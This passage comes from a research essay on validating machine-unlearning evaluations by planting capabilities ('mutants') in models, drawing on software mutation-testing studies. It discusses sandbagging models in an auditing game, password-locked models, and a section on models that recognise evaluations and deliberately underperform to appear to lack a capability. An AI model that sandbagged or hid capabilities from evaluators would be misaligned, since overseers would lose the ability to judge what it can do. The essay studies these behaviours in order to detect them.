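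A cut-off might have solved much of the problem. With tic-tac-toe left out, a rule that flagged only gains above 12 points would have caught Oak on the hacking challenges and Cedar on both those challenges and the puzzles. It would have cleared Baobab on the science questions and the reference model on the puzzles. But such a rule is easy to find after seeing the results, and it would need to be tested on new models before anyone relied on it.

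### Benign models that look guilty

The auditors flagged none of the three benign models in the trial game, which were unmodified. They flagged all three in the final game, where two had odd habits and the third was weaker than it looked. If false alarms were equally likely in both games, three among the six benign models would all fall in the final game only one time in 20. The change in benign models probably explains most of the difference, because the evidence against Baobab and Yew came largely from their own peculiarities, but the tasks and the sandbagging models had also changed.

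Earlier work could not have revealed this because it did not combine benign models with auditors who didn't know the answer. Marks and colleagues had such auditors but no benign models, while *Poser*, another project that Taylor and colleagues mention, had only the benign models.

The 39-model suite has the same weakness as the trial game. Its six clean controls learned a few invented facts in the ordinary way and don't behave oddly. Unlearning often leaves a real model with strange refusals or worse grammar. An evaluation that treats such quirks as signs of hidden knowledge would still correctly judge all six controls clean.

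The easiest remedy is to run the unlearning method on a clean control, using the same forget set. The resulting model never learned the facts, so it has no hidden knowledge to recover, but it should show much of the same damage as a model that did learn them. A builder could also train a control to answer "I don't know" to every question about people, or to handle the question format so badly that a single demonstration improves its answers. Each of these controls would cause a particular kind of false alarm, as Baobab's double negatives did with the probes.

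Controls can be made too difficult. Taylor and colleagues suggest that stricter limits on the distracting habits might have reduced the false alarms but would also have made the test easier. Evaluators are also unlikely to meet a model padded with useless layers to look larger. They should therefore report false-alarm rates for plain and difficult controls separately, so that readers can judge which kind is closer to the model they have.

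## Whether detecting planted capabilities predicts detecting real ones

A mutation score is useful for judging a newly unlearned model only if evaluations that catch planted capabilities also catch the ones that unlearning leaves behind by accident. Software researchers have studied for decades whether tests that catch planted bugs also catch real ones, and their evidence is much better than any available for unlearning.

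### Mutants and real bugs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs. They isolated each fix to get two versions of the program that differed only by the bug. They then built 480 pairs of test suites in which the second suite had one new or stronger test that exposed the bug. If mutants are good substitutes for real bugs, the second suite should also kill mutants that the first missed.

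It did so for 73% of the bugs. Part of this success came from coverage, because a test that runs new lines of code tends to kill mutants there whatever it was written for. The mutation score rose in 94% of pairs when the added test ran new lines, and still rose in 59% when it didn't.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* reports a similar result for 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google. The researchers generated nearly 400,000 mutants in the lines changed by the fixes. They counted a mutant as coupled to a bug if the tests that existed before the fix missed it and the tests added with the fix detected it. They found at least one coupled mutant for 70% of the bugs. A developer who had seen that mutant in time might have written the missing test and found the bug.

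Having at least one coupled mutant is a fairly weak requirement when there are about 260 mutants per bug. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant, but only about a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault. Most mutants are therefore poor imitations of any particular bug, even when the set as a whole is useful.

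The bugs without a coupled mutant are more worrying for unlearning. Just and colleagues examined all 95 of theirs and found that stronger or additional operators, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type, could have covered 32. For the other 63, they could think of no operator that would produce anything similar. At Google, the researchers inspected 50 uncoupled bugs and reached the same conclusion about 23, including mistakes in high-level specifications. They conclude that mutation testing helps check whether programmers implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right one.

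Unlearning could also fail in ways that no mutation operator imitates. Suppose an evaluation catches 95% of a varied set of mutants and has a specificity of 90%. If real failures are just like the mutants, a pass lowers the probability that the capability remains from 50% to about 5%. If instead 30% of real failures are unlike any mutant, and the evaluation catches only half of those, its sensitivity to real failures is about 82%, and a pass lowers the probability only to 17%. The 30% figure comes from software and may be badly wrong for language models, but the example shows that the probability after a pass can depend heavily on the share of real failures unlike any mutant, which the mutation score doesn't measure.

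### The dispute over test-suite size

Larger test suites kill more mutants and find more real bugs, so mutation score and bug detection could be correlated even if mutants were nothing like real bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, drew thousands of random test suites for C and Java programs with known bugs. Most correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when all the suites were the same size.

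They still found a benefit from high mutation scores. Among suites of equal size, they compared the 10% with the highest scores with randomly chosen ones. For bugs where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites' detection rates were higher by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 points in the C programs.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, reject the claim that test suite size explains the correlation. Developers write tests to check particular behaviour, and the suite grows as a result. They don't first decide to write 200 tests and then see how many mutants those tests detect. Holding size fixed may therefore remove some of the effect that the experiment was meant to measure.

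They also have a statistical objection. A suite either detects a bug or doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed score can't reach 1. If a share $p$ of the suites detect the bug, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The ceiling is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the bug and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. For one bug in a JavaScript compiler, 23 of 6,068 tests exposed the problem. A random suite with a tenth of those tests would catch it 91% of the time, so even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of only 0.56. At that suite size, the ceiling was below 0.1 for 15% of the bugs.

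This objection seems right, and it makes the low correlations much less damaging than they look. But neither side shows that a test suite that kills 80% of mutants will find 80% of bugs. Both sides' results support the weaker claim that working to kill more mutants usually gives a better test suite.

The elicitation budget in a removal evaluation corresponds to the size of a test suite in mutation testing. An evaluator who can make ten thousand queries and retrain the model should catch more mutants, and more real failures, than one who asks ten questions. If researchers compared a wide range of evaluations, they would probably find a strong correlation between the detection rates for mutants and real failures just because larger budgets raise both. That correlation would do little to help an evaluator with a fixed budget choose between probes and relearning.

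Mutation scores might be too low rather than too high. Andrews (2005) concluded that faults made by mutation operators were similar to real ones, while faults that people planted by hand seemed harder to detect. Locked and routed models are more like the hand-planted faults, because somebody designed them to escape notice. An unlearning method that fails by accident may hide the knowledge less well.

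### Coupling in neural networks

In a 2025 study, Ahmed and colleagues made the first direct comparison between mutants and real faults in neural networks. They collected 86 reproducible faults, such as bad training data or the wrong loss function, each with a corrected version. They trained each faulty network and its corrected version five times each, and made mutants from the corrected version. An input kills a faulty or mutated copy if the copy gets it wrong and the matching corrected network gets it right.

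Let $k_M(t)$ be the share of copies of mutant $M$ that input $t$ kills, and $k_F(t)$ the same share for the real fault. The study uses two measures:

$$\text{coupling strength} = \frac{\sum_t \min(k_M(t), k_F(t))}{\sum_t k_M(t)}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(k_M(t), k_F(t))}{\sum_t \max(k_M(t), k_F(t))}$$

Here is a small made-up example with three inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
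|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Real fault | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Larger of the two | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The coupling strength is 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, and the overlap is 1.0/2.4, or 0.42. The overlap is lower because its denominator also includes input 3, which exposes the real fault but not the mutant.

Overlap is a safer measure than coupling strength, which can be high even when a mutant doesn't resemble the fault. For example, if a fault makes the network get every input wrong, any input that kills a mutant also exposes the fault, so every mutant has a coupling strength of 1.

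Ahmed and colleagues used DeepCrime to plant faults before training and DeepMutation++ to edit networks after training. DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling strength for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median overlap for 64, with ties counted in DeepCrime's favour. The differences were statistically significant and held across most individual operators. But the typical overlap for DeepCrime's operators was only about 0.15 to 0.25, so even these more realistic mutants mostly failed on different inputs from the real faults.

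Some of DeepCrime's advantage may come simply from retraining. Two healthy networks from separate training runs will disagree about borderline inputs. A DeepCrime mutant and a network with a real fault were both retrained, whereas a DeepMutation++ mutant is an edited copy of the original. The two retrained networks could share some mistakes just because they were retrained. Running the same calculation on a healthy retrained network would show how large this effect is.

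It is better to build removal mutants with the same kind of step that goes wrong in practice. DeepCrime imitates real faults that occur before training. Unlearning happens after training, so DeepCrime's example doesn't mean that removal mutants should also come from training instead of editing. For unlearning, matching the real step favours models made by running a real unlearning method and stopping early, or restricting it to some layers, over models with a switch or a password.

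### Getting the size of the change right

In *TensorMutation*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026) tried to produce realistic mutants without retraining. They assembled 25,252 pairs of original networks and DeepCrime mutants, then trained another network to predict how each planted fault would change the weights. Their tool applies the predicted change directly to a new network. They tested it on 12 networks with known real faults.

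| How the mutants were made | Median overlap with the real fault |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

TensorMutation's lead over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.018$), but its leads over the random changes ($p = 0.168$) and DeepCrime ($p = 0.322$) were not.

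The random changes are a clever control because they alter the weights by the same total amount as TensorMutation but in a random direction, which shows how much realism comes from the size of the change alone. TensorMutation did better on nine of the ten networks where the two scores differed, so what it learned about direction may help, but the sample is too small to be confident. Every method scored zero on the other two networks, probably because their test sets were so poor. One had seven inputs, and the other had 200, of which only two were distinct.

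A mutant also can't overlap much with the real fault if it fails on far fewer inputs, however similar the two are otherwise. In the ten cases with enough data, the typical DeepCrime mutant caused about 24% as many failures as the real fault, and the typical TensorMutation mutant about 35%. For one fault, this difference limited DeepCrime's overlap to at most 0.008.

Removal mutants can be easier to detect than real unlearning failures because they keep more knowledge. Many models in the 39-model suite keep all 48 target facts, while a real unlearning method might leave five. The evaluation could therefore catch every mutant and still miss most real failures. Before comparing kinds of hiding, a builder should match the amount of knowledge in the mutants to the amount that real methods leave behind.

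### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

There is much less evidence for unlearning itself. When Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on other facts from pretraining. They also ran the experiment on random birthdays of invented people, which the models had learned by fine-tuning. Recovery stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for two other methods, gradient difference (GradDiff) and training on wrong answers.

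Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned knowledge may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is. This is a serious problem for mutant suites, which use invented facts because they are easy to add by fine-tuning. However, Deeb and Roger had only one set of fine-tuned facts, and their result could mean either that unlearning removes such facts or that it hides them in a way their method can't undo.

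Other results in the same paper suggest that the knowledge was really removed. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original model's, after both have had the same further training. Lucky guesses count toward it, and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after that training. If the original scored about 98%, as in a related experiment, a model with no leftover knowledge could have a recovery rate of about 32%. A result just under 35% would then mean that almost nothing was left.

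In the related experiment, Deeb and Roger in effect built a model that keeps a known capability. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays until the model got 98% right, then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell to 35%, but their evaluation quickly brought it back to 83%. So the evaluation can recover fine-tuned birthdays that are still in the lower layers. When gradient difference could change the whole model, the same evaluation recovered very little, which suggests that most of the birthdays had been removed.

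This is also a small piece of evidence for coupling, because the same evaluation found both knowledge that the researchers had deliberately hidden and knowledge from pretraining that real methods had failed to remove. But a single mutant can't show whether evaluations that do better on mutants also do better on real failures. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well the result transfers to more natural examples, and they expect their method to fail if each fact is hidden in a different part of the network.

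Later findings fit the same pattern but don't settle the question. By Lee and colleagues' measure, the best version of AltPO came fairly close to removing TOFU's fine-tuned facts, while training on school mathematics restored much of the biology knowledge an RMU model had learned in pretraining. The two results involve different methods and models, so the source of the knowledge is only one possible reason for the contrast. Training on some facts can also improve a model's answers about facts it never learned, as Feng and colleagues found with TOFU. Deeb and Roger ruled this out for the birthdays, but doing so for pretraining knowledge would require a comparable model that never had that knowledge.

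### Traces of the planting

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of facts may also make those facts too easy to find. An evaluator could learn what the builder had planted in one of the leaky AuditBench models just by letting the model generate text freely. There is no reason to expect this kind of clue when an unlearning method fails by accident.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found similar clues in models' activations. They compared the activations of a fine-tuned model with those of the original on the first few tokens of unrelated text. When they added the difference to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the effect, so they suspect overfitting causes it.

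A builder can take the same precaution, and the clean controls offer another. The D models in the 39-model suite learned facts about 48 substitute people through the same sort of fine-tuning as the mutants, so they should carry similar traces but lack the target facts. An evaluation that reacts to the traces will flag the D models as well, and the evaluator will see a high false-alarm rate instead of a misleadingly high mutation score.

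Greenblatt and colleagues warn that password locks may also differ from hiding that arises naturally. Their toy models were harder to unlock when the lock was present from the start of training, so a lock from a short fine-tuning run may be easier to break than hiding that developed over long training.

There are reasons to expect planted capabilities to be easier to detect than real ones, but the evidence on hand-planted bugs is a reason to expect the opposite. Which effect is larger may depend on the evaluation, since a probe may benefit from traces that make no difference to a quiz. Nobody can correct a mutation score by a standard amount without knowing which effect is larger for that evaluation.

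### When the model recognises the test

A capable model might recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform. The small models in a mutant suite can't do this, so an evaluation could detect the planted capability in all of them and still miss a real one in a much stronger model that can recognise a biosecurity exam. Larger mutants would not automatically solve the problem, because training a large model to forget a password-protected list of birthplaces gives it no incentive to underperform when tested.

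This objection is strongest against evaluations that rely on the model's cooperation. If a quiz or a jailbreak is the only evidence, a model that deliberately underperforms can be mistaken for one that has lost the capability. Activation patching and quantization depend much less on cooperation. Training on correct answers also leaves little room for deliberate underperformance, whereas reinforcement learning can reward good answers only if the model attempts them.

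A builder can also plant the ability to recognize a test. Suppose a model answers questions about the target people in casual conversation but acts ignorant whenever it sees a multiple-choice question or a request for a one-word answer. This is a locked model whose password is ordinary conversation, so the builder can easily prove that the facts are there. The model in the sandbagging game that responded to two-space indentation shows that a lock can depend on a cue this small. An evaluation made up entirely of exam questions should fail to detect this mutant's knowledge.

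Such mutants cover only the cues the builder thought of. A strong model could detect others, perhaps an unusual number of questions about one subject. The evaluator should therefore limit any claim about strategic models to the cues in the suite and put more weight on methods that don't need the model's help.

### Who validates the validator

If an evaluation needs validating, presumably so does the test that certifies the mutants, and so does whatever validates that test, which looks like an endless regress.

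It is easy to confirm that a mutant has the planted knowledge. Suppose a locked model gives the right birthplace for all 48 invented people when it gets the password. With 12 possible cities, the chance of guessing them all is less than one in $10^{51}$. If the password doesn't contain the facts, this result is enough to conclude that the model has them, without any further theory of language models. For the clean controls, the builder has to check the training records and the code, which is routine and doesn't depend on a removal evaluation.

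Testing whether an evaluation catches real failures is harder than testing it on planted ones, because the researcher needs models on which unlearning is known to have failed. A strong elicitation method can prove that some models still have the knowledge by producing the missing facts, but it can't prove that the others have lost it. The researcher would therefore collect only failures that this method can find, which may be the ones that are easiest to detect.

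Software has the same gap, since all 357 bugs in the study by Just and colleagues were ones that developers had noticed and fixed. Bugs that nobody has found are missing from the data, and mutants might be poor substitutes for those. Programmers still learn from the bugs they know about. A study of unlearning failures could also be useful, as long as its claims cover only the kinds of failure that somebody can confirm.

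### How to measure coupling for removal evaluations

The direct way to test the fourth premise is to run the same evaluations on planted capabilities and on confirmed real failures, then check whether success on one predicts success on the other. This test would take five steps.

1. Train two small language models from scratch on the same text, with a few hundred random facts about invented people scattered through one copy and facts about other invented people in the other. This gives a model that learned the target facts in pretraining and a clean control, which should avoid the problem that Deeb and Roger found with fine-tuned facts.
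2. Run a range of ordinary unlearning methods on the knowing model, at the settings their developers recommend, and keep the results that pass a simple quiz. Run the same methods on the clean control to get controls with similar damage.
3. Confirm which unlearned models still have the knowledge. A researcher could train each one on half of the facts, test it on the other half, and subtract the score of a clean control after the same training. This test must not be one of the evaluations under study.
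4. Build mutants from the knowing model with each operator, and adjust them to keep about as much knowledge as the confirmed failures do.
5. Fix the verdict rules for several dozen evaluations, covering quizzes, prompts, probes, activation patching and relearning, and run them all on every model.

Chen and colleagues offer a convenient measure for the results. The probabilistic coupling between a mutant and a bug is the chance that a test which kills the mutant also detects the bug. With removal evaluations in place of tests, it is the share of the evaluations catching a given mutant that also catch a given real failure. The made-up results below come from 40 evaluations:

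| Pair | Caught the failure, among evaluations that caught the mutant | Caught the failure, among evaluations that missed the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi-only mutant and failure 1 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Locked mutant and failure 2 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The coupling is 75% in both rows, but only the Hindi-only mutant is useful as a predictor. An evaluation that catches it is three times as likely to catch failure 1 as an evaluation that misses it. Failure 2 is easy to detect, and an evaluation is equally likely to catch it whether or not it catches the locked mutant. Researchers should therefore always report the last column as well.

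The overlap measure from Ahmed and colleagues would also work here, with evaluations replacing test inputs and the share of retrained copies that each evaluation detects replacing the killing probability. It would show which operators produce mutants that are easy or hard to detect with the same evaluations as real failures. A builder could then drop the operators whose mutants never resemble a real failure, or report them separately as tests of deliberate concealment.

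The study would have to be fairly large. If the correlation between mutation score and detection of real failures were 0.5, the 95% interval would run from 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 independent evaluations, and from 0.22 to 0.70 with 40. Many evaluations would be variants of one another, so the real uncertainty would be larger. The dispute over test suites also suggests comparing evaluations with equal budgets and choosing failures that only some of them detect, because the correlation can't be high if nearly every evaluation detects a failure.

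The strictest check would test whether the mutation score predicts detection for new unlearning methods. Researchers could choose the operators using failures from half of the methods, then test the prediction on the other half. Developers need this result because they will mostly want to apply an evaluation to methods that didn't exist when it was validated.

A pilot could start with the unlearned TOFU models that *OpenUnlearning* released. A researcher could confirm many of the failures by training on some authors and testing on others. The models learned these facts through fine-tuning, so the pilot would not show whether the result also holds for knowledge from pretraining.
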